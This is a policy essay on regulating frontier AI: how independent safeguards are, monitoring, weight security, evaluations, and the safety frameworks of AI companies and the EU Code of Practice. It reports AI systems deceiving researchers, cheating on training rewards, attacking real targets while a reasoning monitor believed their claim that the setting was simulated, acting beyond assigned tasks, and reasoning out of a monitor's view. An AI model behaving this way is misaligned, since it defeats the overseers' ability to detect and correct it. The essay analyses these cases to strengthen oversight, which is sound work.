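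That figure describes which mistake two models make, not how often both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides some evidence of how often models fail together. On 1.6% of its test questions, no model was right. Even if 15 models were each wrong half the time, they would all fail on only about one question in 33,000 if their errors were independent. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

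Exam questions and forecasts are only a rough guide to safeguards, but the most serious of Anthropic's incidents gives direct evidence. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor treated the model's explanation as true and missed the incident. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it.

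An inspector could measure this dependence by having testers collect 100 attacks that defeat the first safeguard and try them on the second. With the failure rates in the example, about one would succeed if the safeguards failed independently, and about 11 would succeed if one-tenth of failures were common to both. Without such a test, the duty could easily become a formality, because a company could give one model two sets of instructions and count it as two safeguards.

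### Protecting the model's weights

Developers could have a duty to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The duty addresses uncertainty about who will use the model, since a risk estimate that assumes only vetted customers have access no longer holds after a theft.

Much of the duty to protect model weights from theft is ordinary computer security, which makes it easier to inspect than most other duties. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector could count the accounts with standing access, try to send a large file out of a cluster, and hire a team to attempt a theft.

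The count could still be misleading, because a company might close 90 of 100 accounts and let everyone share the other ten, or tighten its controls only for the week of the inspection. Inspectors would need to arrive without notice and check who had used each account.

The duty also conflicts with publishing weights, which many developers do to let others study and adapt their models. If it applied to every model, it would ban open publication. A regulator that wanted to allow some open models would have to make the duty conditional, starting at a capability threshold. A test that understated a model's abilities could then allow the developer to publish weights that nobody can take back.

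### Releasing in stages, with a way back

Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. It guards against problems that tests before release may have missed.

Suppose a serious fault affects one request in a million, and the first stage has 10,000 users who each send ten requests a day. The fault has about a 10% chance of appearing within one day, 63% within ten days, and 95% within 30. A one-day first stage would technically count as staged release but would probably miss the fault. The regulator would have to specify how much use each stage must include, and the company would have to notice the fault when it appeared. Rare misuse might not show up in any stage, because the early users are usually people the company trusts.

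Stages are useful only if the company can reverse them. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of a model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to win rewards by cheating. It could do so because it had kept an earlier version. After release, a company may hesitate to switch off a new model because customers may have built products that depend on it. A withdrawal plan that nobody has rehearsed is probably a formality, so an inspector could require a drill in which the company moves a sample of customers back to the previous version within, say, an hour.

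### Monitoring and incident reporting

Monitoring deals with the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use. Incident reports let other companies look for the same problem. Anthropic, for example, began the review that found its first three incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached an outside company's systems during testing.

Because having a monitor doesn't show that it works, inspectors could plant harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour and record how many the monitor flags and how long a person takes to respond. Human reviewers are often the weak point. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Its automated search of about 141,000 test records also missed a group of records from tests with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. The company then scanned about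 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

A monitor that works well today may catch less as models change. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might weaken. By December, AISI's tests had confirmed much of the concern. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

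One of those properties is that models have usually had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor can read it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises AISI's finding that a recent model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

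A duty to monitor could lose much of its value even if every company kept fulfilling it. If a monitor catches 95% of planted incidents one year and 70% the next, it misses six times as many, although the company has changed nothing. A regulator could guard against this by requiring a minimum detection rate on planted incidents, and extra safeguards when the rate for a new model falls below that minimum. That would make the duty partly numeric, and the number would be reliable only if models didn't recognise the planted incidents as tests. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in ability must not reduce people's capacity to scrutinise AI.

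### Independent evaluation

An outside evaluator can find mistakes that the developer has overlooked or has reasons not to look for. Preparing for the evaluation can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, before METR had begun its investigation.

An evaluation's independence depends mainly on its terms, which an inspector can read. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. A company could turn a duty to allow independent evaluation into a formality by offering three days with a finished model, choosing an evaluator that depends on its fees, or forbidding publication. Having several evaluators would also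 add less if they all used the same tests.

Independent evaluation brings its own dangers, because evaluators often need models with the safeguards removed. An outside partner's error led to Anthropic's incidents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of AISI's own tests, in which AI agents deliberately given internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its most dangerous tests, restricted internet access and added monitoring during each run before it resumed most of its work. Anthropic now asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. Any duty to allow outside evaluation should probably bind the evaluator as well as the developer.

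### Preserving records of reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A duty to keep these records, along with logs of the model's actions, would help investigators find causes that nobody had considered before the accident.

The records at first led Anthropic's investigation to a mistaken explanation, but the company needed the full records to correct it. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which is what the models had written. By September, it had rerun parts of the records with altered evidence and found that making the surroundings look more real had little effect on one model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements.

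An inspector could pick past runs at random and ask for the complete record of each. The records also need protection from the model. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that companies should treat the systems that store written reasoning and logs as critical to security, because these records have made recent incidents much easier to notice.

This duty becomes a formality if the company keeps all of the model's written reasoning but that reasoning no longer reflects how the model reaches its decisions. This can happen when developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, because the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behavior. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but found that some runs had included it by accident. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this source of evidence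 potentially fragile and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it. A rule could forbid deliberate training on the reasoning text and require checks for accidental cases, but it could not stop models from learning to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Could developers prove that a system is safe?

Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that developers can mathematically prove safe, to get guarantees that testing can't provide. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain how this might work for systems too complex for people to understand. A powerful AI would search for the proof, and a program of perhaps a few hundred lines would check it. People would need to understand only that program and the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark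 proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has at least a quantitative safety bound, as drugs are required to have.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a safety guarantee with three parts: a specification, a model of how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification within that model. The verifier can produce an absolute proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Such a bound could be used as evidence that the system meets a numeric risk limit.

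The world model is the main weakness. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in an analysis's theory, model and calculation. A machine-checked proof nearly eliminates calculation errors, but the theory or model could still be wrong. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues for being "extremely skeptical" of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove that an action is harmless, and nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that some proposals would require biological knowledge far beyond today's. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

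Verification also has a theoretical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every fixed formal system will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computation it has. This is less of a problem for regulators because a developer can choose a design simple enough to verify.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so deciding what to prove is now the harder problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI agents could make verification practical for many parts of the infrastructure around AI models. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also shifted towards this kind of verification. In late 2025, it cancelled the selection for one part of its programme on mathematically assured AI and widened another to include verified software and hardware. It now plans for fleets of AI agents to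 produce verified components.

A realistic duty would require proofs for small, critical parts, such as the software that isolates a test environment or controls access to weights. An inspector could check a proof by rerunning the verifier, but would also have to read the specification, because a developer can prove something useless. A proof that no route to the internet existed would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but a proof that the isolation software followed its settings would not have, because the settings were wrong.

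### Do fixed duties freeze immature practice?

Some of these methods are only a few years old, and a law that requires them could outlast their usefulness. Aviation lends this objection some support. From the late 1990s, its international regulators began requiring companies to find and manage their own hazards, rather than only checking compliance with fixed design rules. Touzet and colleagues attribute the change partly to accidents that design rules had not prevented, which arose from interactions between people, procedures and technology. But regulators kept the firmest design rules, including the one about engine failure during take-off.

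AI practice can change within weeks. In its tests, Anthropic told models that they had no internet access. The company now thinks this may have led models to doubt that the systems they reached were real, and it advises evaluators to instead tell models not to use the internet. A law that had prescribed the old wording in early 2026 would have required companies to keep using it.

The objection is much weaker for access controls, checks on isolation, secure records and rehearsed withdrawals, which other kinds of computing have used for decades. It is strongest for methods that depend on how today's models work, such as reading their reasoning. For those, a regulator could state the result it wants and leave the method to guidance that it can revise quickly. But developers would then have more room to argue that a weak method is good enough, and inspectors would need the expertise to disagree.

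## Do AI companies' safety frameworks already combine limits and duties?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company can revise its own policy within weeks, so it is less likely than a legislature to lock in an immature method. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

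None of these five companies sets a numeric risk limit. They rely mainly on thresholds, but also make some commitments that apply regardless of what a model can do. These commitments are not strictly assurance duties, because they are voluntary unless a law requires the company to keep them.

### What changed between versions

Anthropic's early policies came closest to a limit. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), but it never gave a number for "acceptable". Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

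Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

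The two lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log all important AI development work, assess its models' behaviour and improve its internal tests of safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it also requires them during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal obligations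 and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of its safety framework in April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that this version introduced a new kind of capability level and raised the security standard for misuse risks. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

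Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced a replacement for the company's original framework in the same month. The original covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new one adds loss of control over AI.

### Sorting the provisions

The table sorts the main provisions in the latest published versions.

| Company | Numeric risk limit | Capability threshold | Conditional duty | Always-applicable duty |
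|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | For example, helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as today's | A risk report every three to six months; channels for staff to report violations; a roughly yearly outside check of procedures |
| OpenAI | None | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Testing for the tracked abilities |
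| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | None | Levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards | Stronger security and limits on use | Testing for those levels |
| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | None | Abilities that could lead to severe, large-scale harm | Protections that increase with ability | Assessment in three risk areas |
| xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) | None | "Risk tiers" that the published text does not define | Some features only for trusted users | A full risk assessment every year; encrypted model weights; access controls |

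Several provisions are hard to classify. Anthropic's protections against known biological and chemical weapons began as a conditional duty. Its models have since reached the capability level that requires these protections, and the company promises to maintain or improve them. They now work almost like a permanent duty for its most capable models, although a much weaker model would not need them.

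Anthropic promises that, for its safeguards in general, it will either keep to the practices described in its risk reports or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. But it could weaken a particular safeguard and still keep the promise by disclosing the change, so the promise is closer to a duty to report than a duty to design safeguards in a certain way.

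Another Anthropic threshold contains a number, but it is not a limit on risk because it measures how fast AI abilities are growing rather than how likely they are to hurt anyone. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to cross it is to double the pace of progress, with AI as a plausible reason for much of the increase. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would mean achieving two years' progress in one, which is an improvement of 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18 times.

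xAI's framework has the form of a numeric limit without the number. The company will proceed with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", after estimating their probability and severity and adding a safety margin. Without a published value for the acceptable risk, outsiders cannot tell how large the margin is or whether a model exceeds it.

### xAI's two numbers

xAI used to publish two numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, set these conditions for deploying a model:

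- It had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in an internal test of biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest in fewer than one in two cases on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Both are limits on behaviour in a test. In the invented chemical plant, they would be like a limit on how often the relief valve sticks, with no limit on explosions. A regulator could use such a number to specify how well one safeguard must work, but would need much more information to estimate a risk from it.

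One missing piece is what an attacker can do with repeated attempts. If each rewording of a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 14 tries and a 95% chance after about 60. Real attempts are not independent, so some attackers would never succeed, while others would find a wording that worked nearly every time.

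An average also doesn't show which questions a model answers. A model that answers 49 of 1,000 restricted questions meets the limit whether those answers are scattered facts of little use or cover the one step that has stopped people from making a particular weapon. If a new version answers the same share of questions but gives far better answers, the danger rises while the measured rate stays the same.

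The limit on dishonesty was especially weak, since a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass. An earlier version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), had the same two limits, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls them "near-meaningless". According to that critique, xAI said a coding model's MASK results did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model as a general-purpose assistant. The published condition contained no exception for coding models.

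In December 2025 xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests, but its June 2026 framework removed both of the existing ones. The new framework is broader in other ways, adding the risk of harmful manipulation and treating cyberattacks as a core concern. The earlier version had relied on basic refusals for cyberattacks because xAI's models were less skilled at hacking than a human professional. The numeric thresholds were poor, but removing them was still a loss. An auditor with access to the test could have shown that a model answered one in ten restricted questions, whereas nobody can show in the same way that xAI has misjudged what is "acceptable".

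### Do the frameworks pair limits and duties implicitly?

The best argument that AI companies' safety frameworks already combine limits and duties is that a capability threshold can stand in for a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to use risk limits in this way, and some frameworks contain part of such a limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. Both state how severe the harm would be, but neither sets a limit on its probability.

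Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of the probability such a threshold might imply. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons describes an ability similar to the one in Righetti's AI scenario, which added about 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Anthropic requires stronger protections at that threshold, which implies that it would not accept roughly that much added risk without them.

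The threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company would accept once the protections are in place. About 0.085 points would remain if they stopped nine attackers in ten, and about 0.0085 if they stopped 99 in 100. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and different people could judge that either figure meets that standard. A threshold therefore stands in for only half of a risk limit, because it sets the point at which safeguards must begin but not how well they must work.

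Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further than the policy by assessing the risk that remains. It gives its main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". For example, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, general misalignment that it has not noticed. This conclusion rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way the company trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Each kind of evidence on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

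Like safeguards, these arguments are weaker in combination if a single cause could defeat several of them. For example, a model's ability to recognise tests might affect both the evidence from earlier models and the direct tests. The report lists this possibility among its limitations.

The other half of the claim concerns duties that apply whatever the risk estimate. Several commitments fit, including xAI's encryption of weights and Anthropic's regular reports. Anthropic must also share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and has promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic's commitments help protect against a mistaken analysis by giving more people a chance to notice the error. But most of the companies' commitments govern how a company studies and discusses risk rather than how it builds a model, and none is as definite as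 aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

xAI comes closest to that ban when it describes "redundant layers of safeguards" against misuse. It lists three: training models to refuse, instructing them to refuse, and filtering requests. The first two depend on the same model following the same intention, so one trick might defeat both. The company also applies the list only "as appropriate". In 2024 Anthropic (2026) described four layers that seem more different from one another: controls on who gets access, filters that act immediately, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered tricks. It called the description non-binding.

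The frameworks contain elements of a paired rule but do not form one. Most of their safeguards are conditional, and few of their permanent commitments would physically prevent harm.

### Who judges the exceptions?

A paired rule also needs someone other than the applicant to decide when it is met. Otherwise, a company can miss its own requirements and then loosen them, as Anthropic did. Its first policy required tests every three months and a safety buffer, so that the company would notice a threshold well before a model had six times the effective computing power. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The new policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the specific buffer.

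Anthropic had good reasons for both changes, because rushed tests were less informative and the science was not good enough for a confident prediction about the buffer. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. Even so, it judged for itself that its lapses posed little risk, and then relaxed the requirements it had missed. An aircraft manufacturer that missed a test deadline would have to persuade the FAA that the lapse posed little risk.

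Anthropic has since added some outside control. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. By contrast, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that DeepMind's framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

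The most important exception concerns competition. OpenAI may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the situation has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Anthropic will delay a model that can automate AI research if the company is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments for safety that it can't yet match. It makes no such promise for when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is more likely and is also when the public would most need a limit.

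### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had cyber abilities at the Critical level, its highest threshold. This was a cautious test, because OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

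OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September despite its Critical rating, and in November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not yet specify them, so the effect of its strictest threshold depended on a standard OpenAI had yet to write.

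AISI's later tests suggest that the rating was right. In December 2026, it reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, with no active defenders and the models' safeguards off. The tests confirm the models' ability, but the risk to the public depends on how well the safeguards work when they are on. The 2025 framework sets no maximum failure rate for them.

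OpenAI did withhold a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so the decision was probably costly.

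The company therefore released two models with its highest danger rating and stopped one because of its behaviour. These decisions are consistent if the released models had adequate safeguards, since a capable model that follows instructions may be safer than a slightly more capable one that deceives its developers. But a tendency to deceive is not one of the framework's tracked abilities, and the framework sets no maximum rate of deception. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop a release, but much weaker evidence about what would lead it to stop another.

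### Anthropic crosses a threshold

Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research twice after the February rewrite. In July it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, but the next day it announced that the company had met it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the announcement on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

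Both statements can be true, but together they make it hard to tell which duties already apply. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no individual model has, that duty may not apply yet.

In this case the gap mattered little, because Anthropic had already given METR access to a private version of its August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, nearly four months before the company's announcement. The disagreement shows how uncertain a capability threshold can be even when reviewers have extensive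 confidential data.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent steps as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", but he gives no figure. Anthropic's policy allows a pause in any circumstances but requires one in only a few. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's own discretion probably did more than any published threshold to stop a release. A company under more financial pressure could use the same discretion to go ahead.

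### How have outsiders graded the frameworks?

The most detailed grading is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

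Almost no company had set a numeric risk tolerance or specified a level of AI ability at which it would pause development. This supports the view that the frameworks lack a real limit. The low total scores alone are less informative, because they depend on the graders' belief that AI companies should manage risk as nuclear and aviation companies do. Someone who doubted that AI risks can be estimated would give less weight to the lack of a numeric tolerance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced their frameworks since then.

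Other critics have looked at how much a framework commits a company to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written after the 2025 revision, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance they had to provide, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

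These grades are based on the text of a policy. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would not have raised its score, and a company could get a high score for a detailed framework that it ignored. METR's review of Anthropic is more useful for judging conduct, because the reviewers could compare the company's conclusions with confidential evidence. But the review covers only one company and one kind of risk. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the published version, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

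## Do AI laws and official codes already combine limits and duties?

Laws bind AI companies more firmly than the companies' own safety frameworks, which they can weaken at any time. By December 2026 the European Union, California and New York had passed laws covering frontier AI, and members of Congress had put forward three proposals. The laws impose many duties, some of which apply no matter how low a developer estimates its risk to be. None of the three jurisdictions has set a numeric risk limit for AI. Instead, developers mostly decide for themselves what risk is acceptable and explain their decisions.

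### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail about how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't follow the Code can show compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties, including by recalling a model.

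The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, a company must:

1. identify the risks and write scenarios for how each could happen
2. test the model and estimate the probability and severity of each harm
3. compare the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk, adding a safety margin
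4. go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and start again.

The company doesn't have to produce a number in the second step, although the step sounds like a probabilistic risk assessment. The Code allows a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, but it also allows a single word such as "moderate".

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Commitment 4 of the Code covers the third and fourth steps. For each of the four named risks, a company must define "systemic risk tiers" that are "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". The company may add risk estimates to the definition. The tiers are therefore capability thresholds, and the company chooses where to set them.

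Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each of which completes a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. One company sets its next tier at a success rate of 10% and the other at 50%. Both tiers are measurable, but only the first company has crossed its tier and must apply whatever safeguards it chose for it.

The safety margin could change that result. It must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 56%. The second company has crossed its tier too if it uses that upper value, but not if it adds ten percentage points to the measured 20%. The Code doesn't specify which margin to use.

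Even so, requiring a margin improves on most company frameworks. The company must consider, among other factors, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is evidence about how often such analyses go wrong. Ord and colleagues call that quantity e, and few rules in any industry require applicants to allow for it.

A company must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, which is hard to do with capability tiers. A model might fall just below the tiers for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. To judge whether the combined risk is acceptable, the company needs to know how likely and how severe each harm would be, and the tiers don't measure either.

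The company must send its reasoning, normally without redactions, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report, which is close to a safety case, must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer true. Like the notified bodies that review medical devices, the AI Office can argue that a company has accepted too much risk, but it has no official figure to cite.

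### Which of the Code's duties survive a low estimate?

Commitment 5 requires safety measures that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so they must withstand people who try to defeat them. The Code lists examples, such as filtering a model's outputs, training it to refuse requests and releasing it in stages, but none is compulsory. It also has no equivalent of aviation's ban on relying on one safeguard. A company that considers its risk acceptable with a single filter could argue that the filter is enough.

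Commitment 6, on security, is much firmer. A company must set a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its measures "are intended to protect against". The company writes the goal, but the Code requires it to cover at least two groups. The first is insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The second is outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million, and major hacking infrastructure already under their control.

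The company must withstand that attack whether or not it expects one, much as a reactor must survive a fixed set of accidents. An appendix lists specific measures, including a register of every device that stores a model's weights, 256-bit encryption and a review of access rights at least every six months. The company may replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

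The other main duties also have exceptions:

| Duty | Minimum in the Code | What can remove or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights | Withstand the ten-person team and insiders | Anyone can already download a more capable model |
| Use safety measures | None beyond "appropriate" and robust | The company's view of what is appropriate |
| Have outsiders test the model | Qualified evaluators, for whom 20 business days is usually enough time | The model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company searched and found no qualified evaluator |
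| Report to the AI Office before release | A full justification of the decision to proceed | Up to 15 business days' delay, if the company sends an interim report |
| Report serious incidents | Within two to 15 days | "Exceptional circumstances" |

The exception for weights is sensible, since stealing a model is pointless if a better one is free. The exception for outside testing is riskier because it depends partly on the company's own comparison of two models. If the company's tests understate what the new model can do, nobody outside the company has to check.

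The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyberattack, ten for a death and 15 for serious injury. The deadlines do not strictly follow severity, since a company has longer to report a death than a cyberattack. They probably reflect urgency, because a warning can still limit an attack that is under way.

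Elsewhere the Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice. Its introduction allows less advanced methods only where a company can "conclusively" rule out the risk, so an ordinary estimate that the risk is low should not be enough. The standard will rise if the industry improves, but it may stay low if every company uses the same weak method.

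The Code contains one duty that closely resembles an assurance duty, the duty to protect model weights, and several others about testing and reporting. The duty to proceed only if the risk is acceptable has the form of a limit, but it sets no number, so two companies can comply while accepting very different risks.

### Rules for high-risk AI systems

A separate part of the AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, comes closer to combining limits with duties. The Act defines these systems by their use. They include AI that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that works as a safety component in certain products.

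Article 9 requires a limit. The provider must reduce the risk from each hazard, and the overall risk, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. The law therefore requires a number but lets the provider choose it, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. The number may measure performance rather than harm.

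Articles 10 to 15 supply the duties:

- Article 10 covers the quality of training and test data.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation.
- Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs.
- Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's abilities and limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee.
- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

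Suppose the provider of a bank's credit-scoring system sets a threshold allowing it to wrongly reject up to 2% of good applicants, and tests show a rate of 1%. The provider still has assurance duties to build in logs and a way for staff to override the system. If the provider had chosen a 5% threshold, the duties would be the same, but a system that wrongly rejected 4% would also pass.

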